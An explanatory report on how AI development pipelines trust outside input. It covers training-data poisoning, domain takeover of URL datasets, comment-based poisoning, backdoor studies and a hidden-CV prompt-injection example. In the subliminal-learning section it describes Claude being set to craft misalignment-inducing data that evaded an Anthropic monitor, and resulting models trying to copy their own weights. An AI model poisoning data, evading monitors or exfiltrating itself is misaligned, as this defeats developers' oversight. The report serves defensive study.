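# Hidden benign-input assumptions in AI development pipelines

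## Where outside input enters an AI development pipeline

An AI development pipeline is the chain of work that turns raw data into a usable model: collecting text and images, training on them, testing the result, and writing the software that does all of this. Nearly every step takes in material from people the developer does not employ and has never met, who write the web pages, maintain the software packages, label the examples and file the bug reports. A benign-input assumption is a design choice, often unstated, that lets a tool act on such material as if nobody had tampered with it. For example, a script relies on this assumption if it downloads a dataset and starts training without checking whether the files have changed since last month.

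Trusting outside input is often reasonable, because almost all web pages, packages and bug reports are harmless and a developer could not inspect every one by hand. It becomes a problem when someone notices that a tool will act on whatever it receives and has a reason to send it something harmful.

### From web pages to a finished model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes training as starting with a huge quantity of low-quality internet text and moving to small amounts of carefully prepared material.

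Outside input first enters through the training text. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, collects web pages, and other programs remove duplicates and junk. Anyone who can publish or edit a page can therefore add text to the collection, which is too large for people to read. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, may need 11 trillion tokens. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a website or data vendor can also change its content with no new version number to alert the developers who rely on it. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns developers not to assume that web-scale datasets are clean.

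In the next stage, pretraining, the training program runs through the collected text and adjusts the model's parameters so that the model predicts that text better. It applies the same procedure to every passage that passes the filters, whoever wrote it.

Post-training turns the resulting base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In the scheme that NIST describes, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model, people write example answers for the base model to imitate. Other people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushes the main model towards answers that score well. The answers, comparisons and prompts may come from contractors, volunteers or other language models. Cesarano and Monperrus also describe pipelines that feed customers' usage logs and ratings into later training. Many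 developers start at this stage with a base model that another organisation trained, so everything that organisation took in is also an outside input for them.

Developers use evaluation results to help decide whether to release a model. A testing program gives the model questions from public benchmarks, and a grader scores the replies. If a task involves running code, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the code can reach. The benchmark's maintainers supply the questions and often the grader. The model being tested also supplies input to the evaluation through its replies.

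AI development also involves ordinary software work, where outside input comes from package maintainers, people who report bugs, and contributors who propose changes. Build tools fetch code by name and version from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI or npm. A continuous integration (CI) workflow is a set of automated jobs that build, test and publish software when something happens in its repository. Coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop, work on the same repositories.

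### Trust boundaries and how attacks cross them

A trust boundary is a point where material passes from a party with less control over a system to a component with more. In a public code repository, for example, a stranger can post a bug report but cannot change the code. If a coding agent with permission to change the code reads the report, the stranger's words have crossed a trust boundary.

Researchers draw these boundaries in different places. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists five for models sold as a cloud service: between the customer and the interface, between customers who share the same running system, between kinds of text inside the model's input, between the customer and the provider, and between the provider and its suppliers of data, models and software libraries. Most of a development pipeline's inputs arrive across the supplier boundary. *Agents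 of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, places a boundary wherever content, authority or stored state passes between parties with different privileges. This definition also covers crossings inside a single developer's systems, such as when an agent's saved notes from one session enter the next.

Sources differ on what counts as inside. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, puts the model's core weights (its parameters) in the trusted base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine everything else, and leaves web content and tool output outside it. Zhou and colleagues count checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, among the things that come from upstream suppliers. The first view suits a running agent, which has to rely on its weights, even though those weights were trained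 on material from web pages and contractors. The supplier view is more useful for a development pipeline, because the pipeline built most of what it trusts today from earlier outside input.

Poisoning means placing material in training data to make a model trained on it behave as the attacker wants. NIST gives the example of a dataset that consists of a list of web addresses, where an attacker who buys some of the domains can replace the content that later downloaders receive. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour in a model or program that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, tests that do not include the phrase will not reveal the backdoor.

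Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a hypothetical example in which a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements of a job. The applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

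A supply-chain compromise reaches its target through software or a service the target already uses. An attacker who takes over a package maintainer's account and publishes an altered version of the package can reach everyone whose build tools fetch the update. These attacks can overlap. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply-chain guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) issued with partner agencies in March 2026, notes that poisoned data can also carry an injected instruction.

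### When data acts as code

Much of computer security depends on separating data, which a program stores or displays, from instructions, which it carries out. AI pipelines handle a lot of material that is both data and instructions.

Some formats for saving models and datasets store instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. The program that opens the file follows these instructions, which can include any command. NCSC-NZ describes how an attacker can add malicious code to a saved model and post the model online. The code runs when someone loads the file, even if that person thinks of it as a large table of numbers. Similarly, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) note in *Authority Is Not a String* that a common Python testing tool imports the project's own modules, so checking untrusted code also means running it.

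The problem is more fundamental in language models than in file formats. David C compares them with databases, which attackers once exploited by typing commands into web forms. The fix was to send the database its command and the values separately, so that no value could become a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. They predict the next token from a single sequence that can contain the developer's instructions, the user's request and a downloaded web page. Zhou and colleagues rank these three in descending order of privilege, and observe that nothing in current models enforces the ranking. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in a web page, but this only makes a successful injection less likely. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and suggests that designers regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that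 people can manipulate into using powers they don't have themselves.

### Why the assumptions stay out of sight

The reason is probably partly historical. Much machine-learning software began in research groups, where people exchanged models and datasets with colleagues, and a file format that could save any object was convenient. Developers now use some of the same formats to open files from strangers.

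Such defaults persist because they are convenient. According to NCSC-NZ, safer formats that hold only the model's numbers rarely have significant downsides, yet the agency also cites 2025 research in which malicious model files were still reaching popular sharing sites and passing their security checks. Coding agents also have convenient defaults. Bouras and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as ambient authority, meaning that an agent can act on any file or command within its sandbox just by naming it. Because nobody has to decide in advance what the agent may access, there is no written decision for a colleague to question.

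A developer also depends on a lot of software that nobody on the team chose. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects in production use for AI. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, or about 240 packages per project. Few developers would use the whole set, but the ratio suggests how little of the software anyone picks deliberately. Container images, the ready-made environments in which training jobs run, make the software harder to trace, since one image may build on several others and no single file lists everything inside.

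Build systems hold keys to package registries, model registries and production machines. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a single system may build images, publish packages, export checkpoints and deploy them. If those jobs share keys, malicious code in the least important one can act on all the others. The output will still carry a valid signature because the legitimate system produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus report that this happened with the LiteLLM package in early 2026.

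Delay makes the link between cause and effect harder to see. Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued 34 attacks on agents' memories and document stores, and 31 of them took effect only when the agent later retrieved the planted material. Someone inspecting the agent on the day the material arrived might have seen it behave normally.

### One invented fine-tuning job

Suppose a company that sells billing software wants a model to answer its customers' questions. An engineer downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may copy, fine-tunes it, tests it and connects it to the company's help page. The inputs in this example are typical.

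| Outside input | What acts on it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model file | The loading library, which may run code in the file | The publisher; anyone who takes over the publisher's account; the sharing site |
| Public set of questions and answers | The download script, then the training program | The dataset's maintainers and contributors; owners of any websites it links to |
| Two years of support tickets | The cleaning script, then the training program | Any customer who ever wrote in |
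| Ratings of draft answers | The reward model | The labelling contractor and its workers |
| Extra answers from a commercial language model | The training program | The model's provider; anyone who influenced its training data |
| Training packages and their dependencies | The package installer | The maintainers of every package; the registry |
| Container image | The machine that starts the job | The image's publisher and that publisher's suppliers |
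| Bug reports about the training library | The coding agent that edits the training script | Anyone with an account on the site |
| Benchmark and grader | The testing program | The benchmark's maintainers |
| The tuned model's replies | The grader | Anyone who influenced the training |

The support tickets are the easiest to misjudge because they sit on the company's own servers and look like internal data, but people outside the company wrote them. The NSA advises developers to hold user feedback that goes back into a model to the same security standards as training data, and the same standards should apply to the tickets.

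The parties in the right-hand column differ considerably in what they could do. Dehghantanha's distinction between attackers who control only content and attackers who control a component fits them well. A customer with a grudge might affect what the model learns but cannot directly run a program on the training machine. A package maintainer can, because the package's code runs next to the training data and perhaps next to the key that publishes the finished model. The bug reports fall between the two, because they are only text but the agent that reads them can run commands.

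The engineer could check the base model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, to confirm that the download matches what the publisher released. The hash would not show how the publisher made the model. To learn that, the engineer would need provenance, a verifiable record of where the model came from and how it was built, and would have to trust whoever kept the record. Repeating the training and comparing the parameters would not settle the matter either, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, small variations in hardware scheduling and arithmetic produce different parameters on every run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes checks on models before release, therefore classes backdoored models as a high-impact risk that is difficult to verify.

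### Four grades of evidence

The table shows where somebody could tamper with the job, but not whether anyone has done so to a real developer. This report gives each assumption the highest of four grades that the public evidence supports. The highest grade, "broken in an incident", means that an outsider exploited the assumption against a developer or its users without their consent. "Shown on a live system by researchers" means that researchers demonstrated the failure on a product or service in real use. "Shown only in the laboratory" covers experiments on systems the researchers set up themselves. "No public evidence" means that nobody has published an incident or a demonstration, but the assumption may still be unsafe.

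The assumption that a chatbot can safely learn from whatever its users type was broken in an incident in 2016, when, according to NIST, interaction with users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours. A more obscure assumption applies to the many training programs that switch off parts of the network at random at each step to help the model generalise. Developers assume that the choice really is random, but NIST describes research in which an adversary manipulates it to make the model worse at recognising chosen categories. None of the real-world poisoning cases that NIST lists involves this method, so on that evidence the grade is "shown only in the laboratory".

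The grades record where a failure occurred, not how carefully anyone checked the account of it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, ranks evidence by publication status, with peer-reviewed findings first, then laboratory reports, then preprints. By its count, 37 of the 50 papers were preprints. Both scales are useful, but they can rank the same evidence in opposite orders. A hurried notice of a real break-in may rank above a peer-reviewed experiment on the first scale and below it on the second.

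Public incident reports are also a partial sample, since developers disclose selectively. A company that finds poisoned examples in its own training data has little commercial reason to announce it. Official statements can also lack detail. NCSC-NZ says that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but it names no dataset or model. How much outsiders can see also varies with the input. Anyone can download and inspect a malicious package from a public registry, whereas few people outside a company ever examine its private training set. The record of malicious packages may therefore be longer than the record of poisoned models because more people can inspect packages, and an absence of reports is weaker reassurance about private data than about public packages. Research papers do not correct for this. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that their totals reflect what the literature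 covers and cannot show how often attacks happen.

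## Web pages collected for pretraining

Developers who want web text can run their own crawler or start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new crawl about once a month. Open training sets depend heavily on Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the Allen Institute for AI's training set, and all of FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face publishes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb holds more than 15 trillion tokens of English text from crawls between mid-2013 and mid-2025.

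### From the crawler to the training set

Suppose a gardening blog lets readers comment on each post. The crawler requests a page and saves the HTML, the marked-up text the server sends back. Common Crawl does not run the page's scripts, so it misses anything they would load in a browser. An extraction program then picks out the main text and discards menus, lists of links and similar clutter. Extraction programs differ in what they keep, so two datasets can hold different versions of the same page.

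The text then goes through filters. A small classifier estimates which language each page is in, and developers building an English dataset drop pages that score too low for English. Simple rules remove pages that are very short, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols, along with pages from blocked addresses. Many pipelines add a quality classifier, a small model that scores text by how closely it resembles examples the developers consider good, such as encyclopedia articles or teaching material. The order of these steps varies.

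Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, but not always all of them. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times. Li and colleagues found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. Removing repeats across the whole collection would have reduced the count to 58 million.

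Whatever remains goes into training, including strangers' comments. No step checks whether a statement is true, and only the list of blocked addresses depends on who published it.

Developers who rely on this procedure make three benign-input assumptions: that a page hasn't changed since the dataset's makers saw it, that text which looks good is good, and that an attacker would need to control a large share of the data to affect a model.

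### Pages that change after the dataset's makers see them

Some image datasets contain web addresses instead of the images themselves, because storing billions of images is expensive and republishing them can infringe copyright. Each entry pairs an image's address with a caption. Everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images again, sometimes years later. By then, a domain may have expired and a new owner may have changed what its addresses return.

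Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much this mattered. All ten of the image datasets they first examined listed expired domains that were for sale. For about $60 they could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. To find out whether people still downloaded these old lists, they bought a few expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message and kept a log. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model mislabelled the picture they had chosen in 60% of cases.

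Real downloaders requested files from domains that the researchers controlled, so the assumption that a listed page stays the same is graded "shown on a live system by researchers". The damage to a model is graded "shown only in the laboratory". To look for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different images. They found one, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

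In response, the makers of six of the datasets now provide a hash for each image, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes, possibly because a strict check would also discard many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably changed only because a website resized or recompressed them.

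Text from Common Crawl is less exposed to this problem because the archive keeps its own copy of each page, which a later owner of the domain cannot alter. But if a page was already bad when it was crawled, the archived copy is bad too, and nobody has an earlier, trusted version to compare it with.

Wikipedia shows how this can happen even on a site with active editors. Training sets usually take its text from periodic snapshots, which can preserve vandalism that editors remove soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public editing records that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans on offending IP addresses and limits on editing speed would keep the real figure lower. They suggested holding each snapshot back for a day to include moderators' corrections. They estimated that this would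 catch about 90% of the bad edits that moderators eventually revert, while a five-minute delay would catch half.

### How many documents an attacker needs

In earlier poisoning experiments, the attacker usually controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models look relatively safe because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more of it. At 0.1%, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

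Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Including repeats and some variation in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers tested for it by giving each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and measuring how improbable the resulting text was.

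Inserting 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor. Inserting 250 did at every model size, and the largest model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, even though it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, around 600 times less than the 0.1% in earlier work. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

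The figure of 250 may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and nobody has published the same experiment at the size of a leading commercial model. The behaviour tested, producing gibberish, was also low-stakes, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic, which carried out the study with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that get past a model's safety training or affect the code it writes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

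A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful backdoor in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in the larger models, though it weakened sharply when the poisoned share of the data fell far below 0.1%. So post-training does not reliably remove behaviour learned in pretraining, but a small fixed number of poisoned documents may not be enough to teach every kind of behaviour.

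Both groups ran the poisoned training themselves, so the evidence against the assumption that an attacker needs a large share of the data is "shown only in the laboratory". Both also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the crawler and filters. Anthropic argues that this has always been the attacker's main difficulty.

### What the filters let through

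Graf and colleagues tried to put a number on that difficulty for one kind of outside text, public comments. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment planted on a randomly chosen page would end up in a finished training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that got through the previous stage. For the first, the researchers looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from a crawl in late 2025 and found them on 3.4%. For the other two, they replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with invented ones, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters that Dolma 3 uses. The right-hand column below applies their percentages to a million crawled pages.

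| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The full product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750. The filters apparently did not remove pages because of the planted comments, since pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

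They point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. This makes a small probability easier to picture, but it is generous to the attacker because it assumes someone tries to comment on every page in the crawl and compares a share of crawled pages with a share of finished documents. They also combine their estimate with the 250-document figure from Souly and colleagues. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to comment on nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training set. This comparison is also loose, because the poisoned documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words.

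The estimate could be wrong for other reasons. Websites may have defences against automated posting that are not visible in a saved page, which would lower the first probability. Commercial developers use crawlers and filters that outsiders cannot examine. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

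Graf and colleagues conclude that advertisements do not work as a route into text datasets built in the usual way, although they too let an outsider place text on other people's pages on a very large scale. Browsers normally load advertisements through scripts, which Common Crawl does not run, so the saved page has an empty slot where the advertisement would be.

They then measured how planted text in the training set affects a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of material favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement praising the favoured company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without the planted text did so in 52.5% of cases. This rose to 71.5% when planted text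 made up 0.1% of the tokens, and was 63.7% even at 0.001%.

Instruction tuning, the post-training step in which a model learns from example answers, removed most of the effect. At 0.1%, the largest poisoned model preferred the favoured company in 54.0% of cases after tuning, compared with 51.3% for a clean model given the same tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. These figures are more relevant than the pre-tuning ones because the public mostly uses tuned models.

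Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with a stronger effect in larger models. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that clean tuning can correct a general preference because it affects many ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor affects answers only when its trigger appears.

Researchers made all the planted text discussed so far. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the output of tools that opponents of AI have already put on the public web. Some of these tools are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages. Another is a data-poisoning service, which supplies text and code that read normally but contain deliberate mistakes.

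In the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues confirmed 564 distinct documents from three such sources. Nearly all were tarpit pages, and only 14 came from the poisoning service. They then searched two of FineWeb's 2025 crawls, which together contain more than 443 million documents, and found one tarpit page. They had expected about that many, because the crawl it came from had captured 34 pages from the same tarpit, and their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of that tarpit's archived pages.

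The poisoning service's code passed filtering much more easily. Three annotators checked 164 samples and found that 66.5% were defective, usually because the logic was broken or the code misused a real software library. The public filter for StarCoder2, a programming model, passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Among the checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so the filter barely lowered the share of defective code. The files passed because they looked like normal source code, which is what the filter checks for.

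Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's text passed, depending on which of three public pipelines the researchers used. The stricter pipelines rejected the text mostly because it resembled technical documentation, not because they detected the errors, and they rejected real documentation at least as often.

The 93.6% figure for code only describes what would happen if someone uploaded the service's code to a repository, because StarCoder2 is trained on files from code repositories and the service publishes on the web. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on any of this material.

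The assumption that text which looks good is good failed when a page of nonsense that someone had generated to obstruct crawlers passed the filters of a released dataset. That one page among hundreds of millions of documents is very unlikely to have affected any model.

### Whether poisoned pages have changed a released model

Finding a poisoned page in a dataset is much easier than showing that it changed a model. Anyone can search Common Crawl or FineWeb. Showing an effect on a commercial model would require connecting a particular behaviour to particular training text, which is difficult because developers rarely publish their training sets.

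The most widely discussed candidate is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, and its main aim was apparently to get them into the training data of language models. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, calls this tactic "LLM grooming". The sites mostly repeat material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's articles in Common Crawl, an important source of training text.

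The network's effect on chatbots is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses. Many people took this as proof that the network had poisoned training data. But Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), despite its headline, quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which are the pages a chatbot looks up while answering a question. A chatbot can repeat a false article it finds through a web search even if no such article was in its training set.

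A later academic study found much lower rates. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites.

The two results may be compatible. The academics found that chatbots drew on pro-Kremlin sites more often when a question had received little coverage elsewhere, so a test with many obscure questions would produce a higher figure than one with mostly familiar questions. The lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use, and it is easier to check. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, points out that the academics published their method in detail and NewsGuard did not fully disclose its own. Neither figure separates what a model learned in training from what it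 had just looked up, so neither shows that the network changed a model.

The best evidence that interested parties' web pages affect released models comes from research on ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies. The researchers first compared CulturaX, a public multilingual training set, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

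They next gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from these articles. The models supplied the rest between 3% and 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. To test the effect of such material, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. The researchers also asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and English. Nine annotators found the Chinese answer more favourable to the country's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

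Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on models from 2026. All of them still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed the state media phrases far more often than the older ones.

Together, these findings make it likely that state media has influenced commercial models, but they do not show how much. Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state articles and compare the answers. Some of the difference between languages could come from other Chinese text, since people who write under censorship also tend to avoid criticising the government. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between countries is only a correlation.

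Whether this counts as poisoning is also doubtful. Governments ran these outlets to influence human readers long before language models existed, and the six studies do not show that anyone published the articles to change a model. The grade for deliberate poisoning of web pages that changed a released model remains "no public evidence".

The share of state media in a training set varies greatly by language. Li and colleagues found that state media made up 0.19% of the English pages in FineWeb by 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. State media is hard to avoid when building a model for a language with little text online.

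The share of English state media pages that come from outlets under government editorial control, rather than from independent public broadcasters, also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply the outlets' 2025 classifications to every year, but the 2022 classifications give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the steep increase since 2024 mainly to publishers blocking crawlers. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets changed much less. The independent publishers had good reasons to keep their work out of training sets, but one result is that most of the state media still available to crawlers comes from government-controlled outlets.

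The developers of TildeOpen responded by filtering the Pravda network and other Russian state propaganda out of their training data. They believe they were the first to use such a filter for a language model. The filter considers where a text came from, so it can exclude well-written propaganda that a quality classifier might accept. But someone must identify the publisher first, and because the Pravda sites mostly copy from elsewhere, the same articles can still enter a dataset from addresses that are not on any list.

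## Training data that is bought, labelled or written by models

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and developers choose most of it and often pay for it. They therefore have more control over it than over web pages, but people and models outside the company still write much of it.

Post-training can use example answers, preference ratings, and feedback from people who click a thumbs-up, correct an answer or complain. Text written by other models can replace much of the human work because models produce it faster and more cheaply. Training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, is called distillation.

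Developers who use bought, labelled or model-written data assume that contractors did the work as specified, raters were sincere, and users' feedback reflects the quality of the answers. They also assume that a model's output is harmless to train on if it reads as harmless.

### Contractors, raters and users

A developer that buys example answers usually gives a vendor written guidelines, and the vendor passes the work to people the developer never meets. The developer can check the work by reading a sample, giving the same item to two people, or including questions whose answers it already knows. These checks are better at catching carelessness than tampering, since someone planting malicious answers can do the rest of the job well. Contractors who earn a fixed sum per answer also have a reason to paste in a language model's reply, in which case the developer is distilling that model instead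 of training on the human writing it paid for. An intruder who reached the vendor through a compromised software package could change the answers without any contractor's help.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested what happens when harmful examples get into fine-tuning data through imperfect curation or deliberate contamination. Across 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were significantly more susceptible and learned harmful behaviour from very little exposure. The researchers supplied the harmful examples themselves, so the evidence against trusting a vendor's work comes only from the laboratory.

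Preference ratings affect the model indirectly, through the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual method, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by two points, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Nothing in the formula depends on who made a choice or why, so an insincere comparison counts as much as a sincere one.

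A few insincere raters may not be enough to do serious damage. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr that tried to plant a universal backdoor, a trigger that unlocks harmful behaviour of any kind. The attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that is 5,000, which is probably too many for one rater among hundreds to poison but not for a vendor that supplies a tenth of the work. The grade here is also "shown only in the laboratory".

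Preference data can give a model an unwanted trait even if every rater is honest. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects from existing comparisons instead of generating new text, so whoever assembles a dataset can influence what a model learns from it without changing any ratings.

For user feedback, the grade is "broken in an incident" because of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A developer that stores feedback for a later training run has more time than Microsoft had to notice a coordinated campaign, but could still miss it.

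### Screening one item at a time

Developers can screen this material before training on it. A classifier or language model estimates how likely each item is to contain unwanted content, such as abuse or malicious code. Developers discard items that score above a cutoff or send them to a person for review. This works well when a bad item is recognisably bad by itself.

Suppose the company that sells billing software buys 5,000 example answers, and 300 of them mention payment processors. All 300 are polite and accurate, but 280 recommend the same firm. A screen that checks one answer at a time would pass them all, and a model trained on them would probably recommend that firm too. Counting the recommendations would expose the pattern, but somebody would have to think of doing it.

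In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that had a much worse effect but could still pass a screen. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions in many unrelated situations. Most of the data in those studies was obviously bad.

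The Anthropic team gave Claude two goals. The examples it wrote had to cause misalignment in a small research model trained on them, and they also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to check its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough tries it met both goals. Voss (2026) reports in a news article, *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, that Claude produced nine such datasets. According to Voss, some of the resulting models tried to expand their own capabilities, and in a few tests they tried to copy their own weights. Voss also reports that the effect appeared in both an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and the 27-billion-parameter open-weight model Qwen 3.6, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the target as a small research model.

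Claude could keep trying, so the "every time" in Voss's title is little evidence of how often a first attempt would pass. An outside vendor would not normally have the developer's monitor to practise on. Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the game deliberately one-sided, describe the monitor as one of several defences, and say they never deployed the misaligned models. They suggest using the data to test and improve future monitors.

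More generally, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many misalignment studies, including work on emergent misalignment, use vague concepts and datasets that are not robust, do too little to establish causes, and so read too much into models' behaviour. This objection casts more doubt on how seriously misaligned the models were than on whether the data passed the monitor.

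### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A patient reader could find the pattern in the payment-processor answers. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text whose meaning is unrelated to it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes showed the same preference for cats.

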